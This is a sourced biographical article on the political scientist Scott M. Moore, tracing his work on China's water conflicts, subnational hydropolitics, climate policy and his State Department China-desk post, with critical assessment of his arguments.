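# The career of Scott M. Moore, from research on water conflict to China programs at the University of Pennsylvania

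## Education and first papers on China's environment, to 2013

Scott Michel Moore (born 1985) is an American political scientist who studies China's environment, its technology policy and its relations with the United States. He began with disputes over rivers inside countries, the subject of his Oxford doctorate, and went on to work on China for the US State Department and the World Bank. Since 2018 he has worked at the University of Pennsylvania, which by 2026 listed him as Managing Director for Global Initiatives, Research, and Strategy, a wider post than the directorship in the list below. Moore gives his main posts in a curriculum vitae of April 2026, and the dates are his own:

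- 2012: Ford Foundation Visiting Researcher, Brookings Institution
- 2012–2014: Giorgio Ruffolo Postdoctoral Research Fellow, Harvard Kennedy School
- 2014–2015: Research Associate, Harvard Kennedy School
- 2015–2016: Environment, Science, Technology and Health Officer, China Desk, US Department of State
- 2016–2018: Young Professional and Project Lead for China and East Asia, World Bank
- 2018–present: Director, China Programs and Strategic Initiatives, University of Pennsylvania
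- 2019–2023: Lecturer in Political Science, University of Pennsylvania; Practice Professor from 2023
- 2020–2024: Consultant, China Strategic Futures Group, US Indo-Pacific Command
- 2024–2025: Senior Advisor, Office of the Secretary of Defense

### Water and the provinces

Northern China grows much of the country's grain but has little of its water. In his 2010 article *Security in a drier age (1)*, Moore wrote that the ratio of water use to available water in 2000 was three to four times as high in the north as in the south. Many regions also flood in the wet season and run short of water in the dry season, which makes the problem worse. The government's largest response is the South-North Water Transfer Project, which carries water by canal from the Yangtze basin to the north.

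China's big rivers also cross provincial borders, so when one province takes or pollutes water, the next one cannot use it. Political scientists call conflict and cooperation between political units over shared water "hydropolitics". Most writing on it concerns countries, but Moore focused on subnational hydropolitics, between states, provinces or cities under one national government.

Such disputes can be hard to settle even though China is a unitary state, in which the center can take back any power the provinces hold and the Communist Party leadership in Beijing appoints provincial leaders. The provinces and the governments below them do most of the public spending and carry out most policy, and they have their own farms, factories and tax revenue to look after. This division of power and interests is called central–local relations. Provinces have equal rank, so one cannot give another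 orders, and disputes they cannot settle themselves have to go to Beijing.

The usual explanation for why they would fail to settle it is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each gains more by holding back. In an invented example, two provinces, A and B, share a river. Each can draw either 4 or 6 units of water a year, and each unit is worth 10 million yuan to the province that uses it. Every unit beyond 8 in total dries out the riverbed and costs each province 8 million yuan.

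| | B draws 4 | B draws 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws 4** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 24, B gets 44 |
| **A draws 6** | A gets 44, B gets 24 | A gets 28, B gets 28 |

A earns 4 million yuan more by drawing 6, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore overdraw and earn 28 million each, instead of the 40 million each would have earned if both had held back. Beijing could change the outcome by fining a province more than 4 million yuan for overdrawing, provided it has reliable water meters and is willing to impose the fine.

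On real rivers, the damage from overuse usually falls unevenly. Suppose A lies upstream and B bears all the damage, 16 million yuan per excess unit. If A draws its two extra units, it gains 20 million yuan and B loses 32 million. A then has no reason of its own to hold back, but both would be better off if B paid A between 20 and 32 million yuan not to draw the extra water. Such a deal needs a body that can measure the flow and enforce the terms on both sides.

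### From Kentucky to Oxford

Moore comes from Louisville, Kentucky. In *Can China stop climate change?*, an interview for the University of Pennsylvania's news site (Baker, 2022), he said that he heard about coal and pollution from his soccer coach, an environmental lawyer, and saw the effects of mining while traveling through Appalachia with his mother, a professor of education. At 16 he left for an international boarding school in Hong Kong, one of several "fortuitous accidents" that led him to study China. He said his career "basically ended up combining those two things", the environment and China.

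Moore attended Li Po Chun United World College, according to Princeton University's announcement of his Rhodes award, *Three awarded Rhodes Scholarships; one selected for Mitchell award*. At Princeton he majored in public and international affairs, earned certificates in environmental studies and in Chinese language and culture, and graduated summa cum laude in 2008. He also co-chaired the student newspaper's editorial board.

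Moore won the Truman, an American award for students planning careers in public service, in his junior year and a Fulbright fellowship, which the US government funds for study abroad, in his senior year, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Six win Rhodes, Marshall, Mitchell, Sachs awards*. He was already in Beijing when he won the Rhodes, which pays for graduate study at Oxford; Rhodes Trust's *American Rhodes Scholars-elect for 2009* is dated 22 November 2008. He was one of 32 Americans chosen from 769 applicants. In the Princeton announcement, he said he hoped to build a career on "international environmental cooperation" in government, universities and nongovernmental organizations.

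He spent the Fulbright year with the Environmental Economics and Policy Study Group at Peking University, and wrote a good deal for a general audience. In an opinion article, he and the energy analyst Julian Wong called China's climate policy a step in the right direction and hoped that it was only "a rough draft" of something bigger (Moore and Wong, 2009). Moore also kept a blog, on which he called himself CGS. The posts are breezy, but they show he was close to the diplomacy before the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. In August 2009, he welcomed a report in which Chinese experts urged the government to let emissions peak by 2030, but added that China still badly needed a reliable system for measuring and verifying any cuts (CGS, 2009, *China's emissions to peak in 2030! (?)*).

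Moore earned an M.Sc. in Environmental Change and Management, with distinction, at Oxford in 2010, though the 2008 announcements had named a different course, in nature, society and environmental policy. He completed a doctorate (D.Phil.) in Politics at Oxford in 2013.

### Water as a security problem: the 2009 paper

Moore wrote his first paper on water during the Fulbright year and took it to a conference at Lingnan University in Hong Kong in June 2009. The journal *China Security* published it that year as "Climate Change, Water, and China's National Interest". Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, ran a later version in three parts, beginning with *Security in a drier age (1)* on 9 February 2010.

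The argument starts with climate change, which alters how much water China has and, more troublesome, when and where it has it. Moore cited projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, that the Mekong's highest monthly flows would rise by 35 to 41 percent by the middle or later part of the century and its lowest would fall by 17 to 24 percent. Himalayan glaciers could lose about a quarter of their mass by 2050. Rivers fed by their meltwater would swell, peak between 2050 and 2070, and then lose between a fifth and a third of their annual flow. Xinjiang's main river, the Tarim, gets 40 percent of its water from glaciers.

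Moore then turned to politics. About 23 percent of China's people live in western regions where meltwater is the main source of water in the dry season. These regions, which include Xinjiang and Tibet, are poor and restive. In *Security in a drier age (2)*, Moore described two ways scarcity could lead to unrest. Han Chinese and minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans might compete for the remaining water, especially if Han-run businesses seemed to get favorable treatment. Or people might leave dry land, as farmers in Gansu province were already doing, and bring the tension to places where no land was available for them.

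Abroad, Moore worried most about the Mekong. China controls the headwaters, was building dams there, and had refused to join any binding treaty on the river. He cited research that linked a high density of dams to conflict between states that had no water treaty.

In *Security in a drier age* (3), Moore based his case on the cost of coping with water shortages. He did not predict collapse, because China was rich enough to build its way out of the worst of them. He used the north China drought of the winter of 2008–09 as a preview. It was the worst in thirty years, and about 40 percent of the winter wheat crop was reportedly at risk. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, sent some 2,400 troops to eight provinces, and the army and air force helped. Xinjiang was meanwhile building 59 reservoirs to catch meltwater, at 200 million yuan (about $29 million) a year. Storage costs varied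 a great deal by region. His figures work out to roughly 0.26 yuan per cubic meter in the Xi River area of the south and under 0.12 yuan in the central Yangtze, and he expected storage to become harder and more expensive in the parched north. This spending would take money from other projects, and he remarked briefly that the burden was "almost certain" to raise tensions between provinces and between government institutions, which is the closest the paper comes to the subject of his doctorate.

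Moore's physical claims rest on published projections, and his account of costs rests on actual budgets and deployments. His step from scarcity to ethnic conflict is weaker. He had evidence that people were migrating, but for the conflict itself he relied on an Asia Society report which said only that one could "foresee the potential" for it. He called it unclear whether climate change would threaten China's total food supply. This caution was reasonable, since CGS reported that another participant at the Lingnan conference presented a thorough study suggesting that food production would stay largely unchanged under most IPCC scenarios, though with large local differences and expensive adaptation.

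A harder difficulty is that the argument could favor adaptation over emissions cuts. *Climate change as a security issue for China* (CGS 2009), a summary of the draft, said that treating climate as a strategic issue could help push Beijing to cut emissions. Andrew Holland, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, liked the piece, and noted in a comment under it that work on climate and security had concentrated on weak and failing states. But he feared that Chinese leaders were coming to believe they could simply adapt and skip the cuts. Moore's premises are compatible with that belief. As in the two-province problem, the incentives differ: a reservoir in Xinjiang serves Xinjiang, while the benefits of China's emissions cuts are spread across every country, and those cuts alone would not save the glaciers. A government that thinks only of its own security therefore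 has a stronger motive to build reservoirs than to close coal plants, unless it expects others to cut as well. Moore did recognize the reverse dependence, writing on the blog that any formula agreed at Copenhagen would be meaningless without a firm commitment from China.

### Core interests: the 2011 article

The Chinese government was ambivalent about calling climate change a security matter. Officials at home spoke of water shortage as a threat to the nation's survival, but China opposed any debate on climate in the UN Security Council, and the state newspaper *China Daily* called the security framing "conspiratorial". Moore attributed this opposition to China's long-standing objection to interference in other states' domestic affairs and its wish to avoid binding limits on emissions.

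His second paper as a student, "Strategic Imperative? Reading China's Climate Policy in Terms of Core Interests", took up this subject in the journal *Global Change, Peace & Security* in 2011. The CV lists it in volume 22, number 4, but its page numbers, 147 to 157, fit a special section on China and climate change in volume 23, number 2. The guest editor's introduction to that section, *Peace, security and global climate change* (Harris 2011), ends on page 145. In it, Harris argues that international efforts to limit warming will certainly fail unless China plays a major part, which was also Moore's view before Copenhagen.

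In Chinese diplomacy, "core interests" are those the Chinese government says it will not bargain over. The official list includes sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, the political system, social stability and sustainable economic and social development. In a study of the Chinese debate over the term, Zeng, Xiao and Breslin quote Xi Jinping's promise that China would "never sacrifice our national core interests".

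Moore's title proposes reading climate policy through this list, which raises the question of whether China acts on climate because its own priorities require it or mainly because other countries press it to. The answer matters to a negotiator because Beijing will cut emissions without being paid or threatened if doing so protects a core interest, but pressure will achieve little if cuts endanger one. The 2009 paper contains evidence for both possibilities. Drought in the north and unrest in the west threaten development and stability, which is a reason to act, but binding limits threaten growth and outside inspection affects sovereignty. The list is therefore more useful for explaining why China had ambitious programs at home but refused to sign binding targets abroad at the time than for predicting which interest will win when two conflict.

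Moore returned to the point eight years later in *China's Pivot on Climate Change and National Security* (Moore and Melton 2019). He and Melton named sovereignty as the main reason for Beijing's long reluctance, writing that the government feared Western powers would use talk of a climate crisis to justify intervention and force China to slow its growth.

### The doctorate

For the D.Phil., Moore turned from climate diplomacy to the politics of rivers within countries. Moore's thesis, *Dilemmas of regional governance* (2013), compares how the United States, France, China and India manage their river basins. It examines how governments can deal with political and economic problems that arise at the "meso" scale, above the local level and below the national one. A river basin is a good example because its boundaries seldom match those of any government. One province is too small to manage it,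 and the national government has many other basins and concerns.

The thesis covers two federations, the United States and India, and two unitary states, France and China. All but China are democracies. An obstacle found in all four countries therefore cannot come from federalism alone or one-party rule alone. *Scott Moore*, a profile on the website of the Scholars Strategy Network, an American association of academics, lists two such obstacles among the thesis's findings. Local and regional governments lack the incentives and institutions to cooperate directly with one another, and rural areas that depend on irrigation have more political influence than their population would suggest.

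The first of these is the problem of provinces A and B. The second helps explain why a payment from B might not solve it. A's government would get the money while A's farmers would lose the water, and farmers with enough influence can block a deal even if it would leave the province as a whole better off. It is less clear how farmers get such influence in China, where they cannot vote a government out. The 2009 paper suggests one way, since it describes a leadership anxious to protect the rural poor from food price shocks. A comparison of four countries can show that an obstacle recurs, but it is too small to measure how much each obstacle matters.

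By the time he received the degree, Moore had spent part of 2012 at Brookings and begun his fellowship at Harvard. He also wrote articles on China's water for the *New York Times* and on the American West's "water wars" for the *Los Angeles Times* in the spring of 2013. His later book, *Subnational Hydropolitics* (Moore 2018), covers the same four countries at greater length.

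## Research on water conflict inside countries, 2012 to 2018

Moore had time at Brookings and Harvard to turn his thesis on river basins into articles and then a book. In 2012 he worked in the John L. Thornton China Center at Brookings, a think tank in Washington. Italy's environment ministry then funded his research at Harvard, where he stayed until 2015. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, according to the biography that accompanies *Water Wars* (Moore 2018), an interview with the research group China Water Risk.

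Moore mostly studied water conflicts between provinces or states within a country. He now discussed international rivers such as the Mekong mainly as places where a dispute between provinces might spread to other countries.

### The 2014 article on China's provinces

Moore published *Hydropolitics and Inter-Jurisdictional Relationships in China* in *The China Quarterly* in August 2014. He had consulted the paper's Chinese web sources in the spring of 2012, before he finished his doctorate. He examined disputes over large dams, how much water each jurisdiction may take, and pollution that flows downstream. In all of them, he found local governments pursuing their own interests at their neighbors' expense.

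His explanation depends on the difference between vertical and horizontal control. A provincial water official answers to both the ministry in Beijing and the provincial leadership, an arrangement known as *tiao-kuai*, or lines and blocks. According to Moore, this arrangement and the Party's hold on appointments keep a province's policies reasonably close to Beijing's but do little to contain conflict between provinces. As he later told Beth Walker, in *Book: Water conflicts in India and China*, local officials have strong incentives to maximize growth and few to cooperate with their neighbors. A governor can therefore be loyal to Beijing and still send polluted water into a neighboring province. Moore thought the shortage of formal procedures for settling such disputes was a major barrier to solving China's water problems.

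The plainest example is a dispute over pollution in 2001, when residents of Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang province, were fed up with dirty water coming down from Jiangsu. As Moore told it, they dammed the shared waterway by sinking old boats in it, and the dirty water backed up across the border. China's 2002 Water Law then set out steps for handling disputes, standards of evidence, and punishments for officials who neglected their duty to resolve them. So some formal procedures existed on paper by the time Moore complained that they were scarce, although he still saw few mechanisms for cooperation in 2018. Beijing preferred to appoint "river chiefs", local officials who answer for water quality within their own jurisdictions, which is another form of vertical control.

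Water allocation fits the argument less well, because the provinces cooperated on a plan that would use up the Yellow River's water, and the central government then tried to fix the problem. *Legitimacy, Development and Sustainability* (Moore 2018), a history of Chinese water policy, describes how officials drew up the 1987 plan that divides the river among the provinces. They consulted each province at length about its future needs, including the water Shanxi would want for processing coal, but almost entirely ignored how much water the river itself needed. By the late 1990s, the lower Yellow River rarely reached the sea. Beijing then switched to strict central control, and from 1998 it made provinces submit their withdrawal plans in advance for approval.

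### Gansu, Ningxia and the Heishanxia dam

For the 2014 article, Moore drew on material from both sides of a dispute between Gansu and its downstream neighbor, Ningxia. They have argued since 1952 about damming Heishanxia, or Black Mountain Gorge, where the Yellow River flows from Gansu into Ningxia. The gorge is the river's last free-flowing stretch suitable for a tall dam, according to Dialogue Earth's *Yellow River dam debate rekindled*.

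The gorge has two possible dam sites. Xiaoguanyin is near the provincial border, and Gansu counted it among its own planned power stations. Daliushu is 48 kilometers downstream in Ningxia, just above the mouth of the gorge. Zhang, a senior engineer in Ningxia's water department, made Ningxia's case in the early 1990s in *论黄河大柳树高坝枢纽的战略地位* ("On the strategic position of the Daliushu high dam"). By his account, a 1954 plan put a high dam at Xiaoguanyin and a low one at Daliushu, and a 1958 proposal replaced both with a single high dam at Daliushu. Design institutes then opposed the Daliushu dam because they believed an active fault ran along the river there. In 1980, a survey institute that had drilled the site and tunneled under the river reported that the fault did not exist, which reopened the choice between the sites.

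In *Hydroelectric Exploitations on the Upper Reach of the Yellow River in Gansu*, Li (2004) gave the figures for Xiaoguanyin on behalf of Gansu's provincial government. The table lists them next to Zhang's figures for Daliushu.

| | Xiaoguanyin (Li) | Daliushu (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 7.02 billion m³ | 11 billion m³ |
| Generating capacity | 1,440 MW | 1,920 MW |
| Output per year | 5.57 billion kWh | 8 billion kWh |
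| People to resettle | 51,869 | 59,179, of whom 56,164 in Gansu |
| Farmland flooded | 3,120 hectares | 3,321 hectares, of which 3,167 in Gansu |

Gansu would have to move more than 50,000 people if the dam were built at either site. Building at Daliushu would add only about 4,300 to that number, but it would put the dam and its power station in Ningxia, while Gansu would bear about 95 percent of the flooding and resettlement.

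Ningxia mainly wanted irrigation. Canals from a reservoir at the mouth of the gorge could reach the dry plateau on both banks directly, whereas canals from Xiaoguanyin would have to cross 50 kilometers of mountains and gorge. Zhang estimated that the dam works would cost 3.7 billion yuan for Daliushu and 3.5 billion for the two-dam scheme. With the main canals and the coal-fired plants needed to make up for lower hydropower output, his totals were 7.25 billion for Daliushu and 9.5 billion for the two-dam scheme.

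On these figures, choosing Daliushu would have saved more than 2 billion yuan, some of which could have gone to Gansu as compensation. Zhang proposed roughly this, arguing that Gansu should get at least as much from a dam at Daliushu as it would have got from one at Xiaoguanyin. The bargain resembles the earlier invented example, in which province B pays province A. But Zhang was arguing for his own province, so Gansu had reason to doubt his arithmetic. Moore's point about missing procedures applies most strongly here, because a promise to share benefits is worth little if nobody can enforce it.

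The provinces eventually agreed on a single tall dam in Ningxia, with an arrangement for sharing the benefits. In April 2023, a public notice from the Gansu Provincial People's Government, *甘肃省人民政府关于禁止在黄河黑山峡水利枢纽工程占地和淹没区新增建设项目及迁入人口的通告*, froze new building and most in-migration in 46 villages that the project would affect. Ningxia had only seven such villages, according to the South China Morning Post's *China puts upper Yellow River dam plans on the fast track*. By then the planned capacity was 2.6 gigawatts, and the project could displace 73,000 people and submerge 6,400 hectares of farmland. The chief engineer of Gansu's water department thought construction might start in three to five years.

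The provinces argued for seventy years, which is good evidence that Beijing's authority over each of them did not settle their disputes. But their rivalry may not have caused the whole delay. Beijing has the final say on such projects, so it could have picked a site at any time, and perhaps it did not want the dam badly enough. Dialogue Earth linked the project's revival partly to better prospects for the western route of the South-North Water Transfer Project, for which the reservoir would be a key stop. Some experts oppose building the dam at all because existing reservoirs can hold more than the Yellow River's entire annual runoff.

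### The South-North Water Transfer Project

Moore's other 2014 article, in the journal *Environmental Politics*, was about the transfer project itself. Chinese planners discussed moving water between basins as early as 1959. In 1978 the Party approved three routes in principle and gave priority to the eastern one, to relieve shortages along the lower Yellow River.

In his later history, Moore grouped the article with work that treats water supply as a tool the state deliberately uses to govern, favoring some areas over others. He also cited it on the tensions in Chinese policy between administrative orders and markets, and between state regulation and public participation. Severe water quality problems on the project had weakened public confidence, and building more canals could not restore it.

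The project also shows that vertical control has limits. In a talk at Penn, Moore explained that several cities refused to buy the transferred water because groundwater or desalinated water was cheaper (summarized in *Focus on the Local When Discussing China's Water Management*, from the university's Center for the Study of Contemporary China). Beijing could build the canals, but it evidently had trouble making cities pay for the water. This seems to conflict with Moore's claim that central control effectively limits differences between Beijing and local governments, unless the claim covers only broad policy and not the price of water.

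### *Subnational Hydropolitics*

Oxford University Press published Moore's book in July 2018. Moore wanted to know why states and provinces so often fail to cooperate over water, and why the same disputes last for decades. They share laws, political parties and markets, which should make cooperation easier for them than for countries.

Moore's explanation begins with identity politics. A state's politicians can win support by telling voters who share a language or ethnicity that the state next door is stealing their water, because water affects people's livelihoods and stirs strong emotions. The accusation can also distract from other failures, outflank an opposition party, or help a state demand more autonomy. The next set of politicians finds it just as useful, so politicians have a reason to keep a dispute going even if both states would gain from ending it.

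Decentralization gives state governments their own powers and budgets, which they can use to obstruct a basin-wide agreement, and their leaders answer to local voters. Responsibility is also split among agencies, and each government has information that the others lack. In Moore's account, cooperation under these conditions tends to be ad hoc and to cover simple problems, such as pollution from a known source, while the division of water remains contentious.

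Outside groups such as nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) and research institutions, which Moore called third parties, can break the pattern. If the political system allows them to participate, they can form alliances with national leaders and build support for river basin institutions strong enough to prevent and resolve disputes.

The most dramatic case was in the United States, where Arizona's governor, B. B. Moeur, declared martial law in 1934 and sent National Guardsmen with machine guns to stop construction of Parker Dam on the Colorado River. He feared that California would gain a permanent claim to the water. A small fleet of boats, the "Arizona Navy", patrolled nearby. But the country also has the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Delaware River Basin Commission, among the most powerful basin institutions in the world. All these rivers are under one constitution, so federalism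 alone cannot explain why some have strong institutions and others do not. Lawsuits have been a poor substitute for such institutions. *Ending Water Wars*, a Kleinman Center podcast with Moore, noted that a Supreme Court decision in June 2018 left a decades-long dispute between Georgia and Florida unresolved.

India's central government has unusually broad constitutional powers over the states, yet water disputes affect almost every major river basin. Moore's main case is the Krishna in the south. State politics grew more bitter after ethnic parties emerged in the 1960s, and national governments usually depend on coalitions. Moore explained to Walker that these governments are reluctant to alienate a whole state by siding with its neighbor, so they leave the disputes to the courts, which are slow and badly suited to resolving them.

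He also gave Walker the example of the Munak Canal, Delhi's main water supply route, which members of the Jat community seized in 2016 after a court denied them status as a protected class. The seizure shows people using water as a weapon in an identity conflict, but it is weaker evidence for the book's main mechanism, in which politicians in one state stir up resentment against another state.

The Chinese case, which centers on the Yellow River, shows that such conflicts can occur without competitive elections. France, by contrast, has had relatively little conflict over its rivers, which it has managed since the 1960s through Water Agencies with basin committees. According to Moore, water users elect half of the committee members, and a quarter represent civil society. The agencies can raise revenue and decide how to spend it, and scientific committees advise them. He thought this combination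 of broad representation and real capacity was the best model available.

### Does the theory hold up?

China is an obvious problem for the theory that decentralization causes water conflict. *China’s domestic hydropolitics* (Moore 2018) argues that China is politically centralized but has a markedly decentralized economy and finances, and that this creates considerable conflict between jurisdictions. This is a fair description of China, but it stretches the concept of decentralization, which means constitutional powers in the United States and control over money in China. If either counts, most large countries are decentralized and the theory becomes hard to refute.

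The amount of conflict also does not correspond to the degree of decentralization. Moore called India one of the world's most centralized federations, yet its disputes are exceptionally persistent. France has given regional bodies powers over water, and he treats those bodies as the success story.

Identity politics is also a poor explanation for water conflict in China. Gansu and Ningxia argued about flooded land, electricity and irrigation, and their leaders had no elections to win. Moore himself attributed competition between Chinese officials to the pressure to deliver growth. The theory would cover all four countries if it claimed only that local leaders fight over water when their careers depend on local results, whether votes or economic output. Identity would then be one reason among several, and would probably matter more in India than in China.

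Scarcity is the main rival explanation for water conflict. Moore addressed it in his commentary on "water wars", the popular idea that countries will increasingly fight over water. In *The Water Wars Within*, an essay published by Climate Diplomacy, he wrote that he had expected severe scarcity to drive conflict but found the opposite. A moderate drought in the Krishna basin in the mid-1980s led to farmers' protests, which he regarded as temporary tension. The states along the Colorado River had fought in the courts and in Congress during decades when the river generally carried more water. After a severe drought began in the late 1990s, they made a series of agreements to share the shortages.

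These cases show that scarcity need not lead to conflict, and Jiaxing shows that conflict can break out over dirty water rather than too little of it. They are weaker support for Moore's claim that identity politics is the cause. Federal officials were brokering agreements on the Colorado over much the same period as the drought, so it is hard to tell whether the drought or the officials brought the states together. The drought may have done so by giving the federal government a reason to step in. France's rivers also run short less often than the Colorado or the Yellow River, which might partly explain the lack of conflict there.

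Four countries can also cover at most four of the 16 possible combinations of identity politics, decentralization, access for third parties and scarcity, each of which can be present or absent. Comparisons within a country help, such as comparing the Delaware with the Colorado, or the Colorado before and after the late 1990s. Moore also surveyed ten countries early in the book. But a better way to separate identity from scarcity would be to compare pairs of equally dry rivers that differ mainly in whether a language or ethnic boundary runs between the states that share them.

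Reviewers liked the book and did not press these points. John Burch Jr. of the University of Tennessee at Martin called it "timely and masterful", and the review magazine *CHOICE* used the same words and highly recommended it. Ashok Swain of Uppsala University wrote that subnational water conflict had not received enough attention and that Moore had analyzed it carefully. In summarizing the book, Swain attributed cooperation to regular participation by the competing local actors, while Moore emphasized outsiders. French basin committees include both, so the French case cannot be used to tell which matters more.

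The difference matters in practice because Moore's advice to governments relies heavily on outsiders. He wanted laws that give NGOs a right to be heard on water decisions, and more national leaders willing to take on what he called a "thankless task". Walker said that many governments were becoming more hostile to NGOs. Moore replied that involving them could be contentious in the short run but brought irreplaceable benefits, and that NGOs should work more with local governments instead of always lobbying national ones.

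Moore told Walker that he had not fully explained in the book how domestic disputes shape China's and India's behavior on international rivers. He had found no direct link in China's case, but he suspected one, since local governments compete to build dams for economic reasons and seldom consider the effects on neighboring countries.

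## The State Department and the World Bank, 2015 to 2018

Moore returned to climate policy, the subject of his first papers, near the end of his time at Harvard. In June 2015 the journal *Nature* published a comment he wrote with five other researchers, led by Zhu Liu, also at Harvard. *Steps to China's Carbon Peak* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2015) set out how China could keep its promise that its carbon emissions would peak by 2030. China produced a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide in 2013, and without new measures its emissions would rise by more than 50 percent in the next 15 years.

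The researchers wanted China to bring annual growth in emissions below 2 percent, raise the share of renewable energy to 30 percent and set up a national market in emissions permits, according to Carbon Pulse's *Academics call for national CO2 cap to curb China’s emissions* (2015). The first goal may look modest, since a rise of 50 percent over 15 years is only about 2.7 percent a year. Growth of 2 percent a year would still raise emissions by 35 percent over the same period, so slowing growth is only a step toward a peak.

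In an emissions market, the government issues permits to emit, and companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that cannot. Whether total emissions fall depends on how the government sets the number of permits. An absolute cap fixes the total, while a relative target limits emissions per unit of economic output. If an economy grows by 7 percent a year and meets a target to cut emissions per yuan of output by 3 percent a year, its total emissions still rise by nearly 4 percent a year. Chinese officials had not said which kind they would start with, and Liu and his co-authors called for a national cap. They proposed starting with power generation, ferrous and non-ferrous metals, construction, chemicals and aviation, and letting the existing pilot markets grow into regional ones.

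Provinces would have different deadlines. Rich coastal provinces such as Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu would peak early, perhaps bringing emissions per person below the European Union's before 2030 or even 2020. Shanxi, Ningxia and Xinjiang could peak after 2030, because they still had more infrastructure to build. This seems fair, but Guangdong could meet its target by buying goods and electricity from provinces with looser targets, so emissions would move inland instead of falling. A national cap would prevent this, since extra emissions in Ningxia would use up permits that someone else needed.

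The comment also called for better reporting and verification of emissions, which Moore had wanted since before Copenhagen. A company that underreports its emissions can sell permits it should have used, so the market would pay for cuts that never happened. Electricity pricing also discouraged the use of renewable power, because the government fixed the price of power delivered to the grid and renewable power cost more than power from fossil fuels. Liu and colleagues wanted prices that respond to demand, less monopoly power for state companies such as PetroChina and Sinopec, and a carbon tax on transport and some other sectors.

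The plan would be hard to carry out because every province has a reason to describe itself as one of the developing regions that deserve more time. Moore knew this problem well from his research on rivers. Dividing a national cap among provinces is much like dividing the Yellow River, and the 1987 water plan had given too much weight to what provinces said they would need.

### A fellowship in government

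Moore lists a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank and membership organization, under 2014 and his State Department post under 2015–2016. Most of what is known about his time at the State Department comes from his own biographies, but the Council's *2015 Annual Report* (2015) also lists "Scott Moore, Harvard University" among its fellows for 2014–2015 and gives his placement as the State Department.

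The council started the program in 1967 to let scholars work in government or other policy jobs and officials work at universities and think tanks. At the time it gave about ten twelve-month fellowships a year to Americans and permanent residents aged 27 to 35. Moore was therefore a temporary expert at the department, not a career diplomat.

The two sets of dates may differ because Moore had to wait for a security clearance, though nothing confirms this. Fellows who go into government usually need one, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns applicants on its *International Affairs Fellowship* page that the process can take long enough to change their start date. Moore later said that he spent a year at the department and was there for the year leading up to the Paris Agreement, the climate accord of December 2015.

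### The China desk

Moore was an Environment, Science, Technology and Health (ESTH) Officer in the Office of Chinese and Mongolian Affairs. Much of the American government's scientific work with other countries happens under agreements between an American agency and its foreign counterpart, and the State Department coordinates this work. According to the U.S. Embassy's *Environment, Science & Technology* page, an embassy's ESTH section helps the agencies make contact and oversees their work under the agreements. An officer on a country desk handles the same subjects from within the department. The job is mostly coordination, and the officer need not be the government's leading expert on any of these subjects.

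China was a large part of this work. The National Research Council's *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015) cites 2014 State Department data showing 96 full-time and 223 part-time ESTH officers overseas. Beijing had nine of the full-time officers, more than any other post, along with three part-time officers and seven local staff.

In an interview with the environmental policy scholar Angel Hsu for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2022), Moore recalled arriving soon after graduate school with a narrow specialty and receiving this whole portfolio. He said that expecting one person to cover so many technical fields had sounded "somewhere between laughable and downright dangerous", and still did. But he came to see connections between the subjects, at least for China.

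Gifford Wong, an earth scientist who also joined the office through a fellowship, had a similarly wide portfolio that covered oceans, polar issues, energy, public health, wildlife trafficking and space, according to the Wilson Center's *Gifford Wong* profile. The office gave both fellows broad technical portfolios on short placements, though two cases are too few to show how it usually filled such jobs. Fellows bring recent scientific training, but they take their contacts with them when they leave. In 2025, The Foreign Service Journal published a complaint that the department's access to scientific advice still depended too much on personal networks, and that ESTH posts abroad were unevenly spread and short of resources.

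Moore had already worked on clean energy cooperation for the Energy Department's China Office and attended several United Nations climate meetings as a nongovernmental delegate, according to his Scholars Strategy Network profile. Hsu remembered that both of them had been at Copenhagen.

### What the two governments did

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets in November 2014, before the dates Moore gives for his post. Their governments then spent much of 2015 preparing for the Paris climate conference. In June, senior officials met for the yearly Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The strategic talks produced 127 listed outcomes, 44 of them on climate, energy or the environment, according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2015). Those 44 included a project on cleaner ports and two pilot projects to capture carbon dioxide and use or store it.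 The count indicates how much of the agenda these subjects took up, but not how much the projects achieved, since a small pilot and a renewed pledge to cut emissions each count as one outcome.

Xi's visit to Washington in September brought more specific promises. The two presidents issued a joint statement setting out a common vision for the Paris agreement, according to the White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). China promised a national emissions market by 2017, $3.1 billion to help developing countries deal with climate change, and a system for running the electricity grid that would favor low-carbon power, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Joint US-China Climate Announcement a Game Changer* (2015). The market and the grid change resemble what Moore and his co-authors had asked for in June. But they probably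 were not the source of the market idea, because Chinese officials had already announced plans to start one in late 2016 or early 2017.

Obama and Xi met again in Paris on 30 November, the opening day of the conference, and repeated their support for an ambitious agreement, according to the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) later credited the two countries' leadership with a major part in reaching the agreement. The administration was assessing its own diplomacy, although a successful agreement is hard to imagine without the two largest emitters.

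The cooperation on Ebola concerned the epidemic then under way in Africa. In June 2015 the United States and China promised to help the African Union build centers for disease control that could fight such epidemics, China Daily reported in *China, US conclude strategic talks with substantial results* (2015). The 2016 round of the dialogue had separate sessions on ocean conservation and wildlife trafficking, according to the Chinese closing remarks kept by the USC U.S.-China Institute.

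### Moore's part in it

According to his biography at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Moore developed and coordinated "all aspects" of the two countries' joint work on the environment. By the same account, he also spent much of his time on ocean conservation, civil space and the Paris Agreement. Moore describes his work on the Paris Agreement in nearly the same words on his own website, so neither account independently confirms the other.

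Moore's job makes the claim about Paris plausible, because someone on the China desk had to collect material from the agencies and prepare statements and briefing papers, and climate was at the top of the agenda. "All aspects" can only mean coordination, though, because the agencies had their own agreements with Chinese partners and ran their own projects. None of these accounts identifies a sentence in the joint statements or a commitment that came from Moore.

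In the interview with Hsu, Moore mentioned the Ebola epidemic as one of the problems on which the two governments were cooperating while he was there. He does not claim to have worked on it himself, and his biographies do not list it among his tasks.

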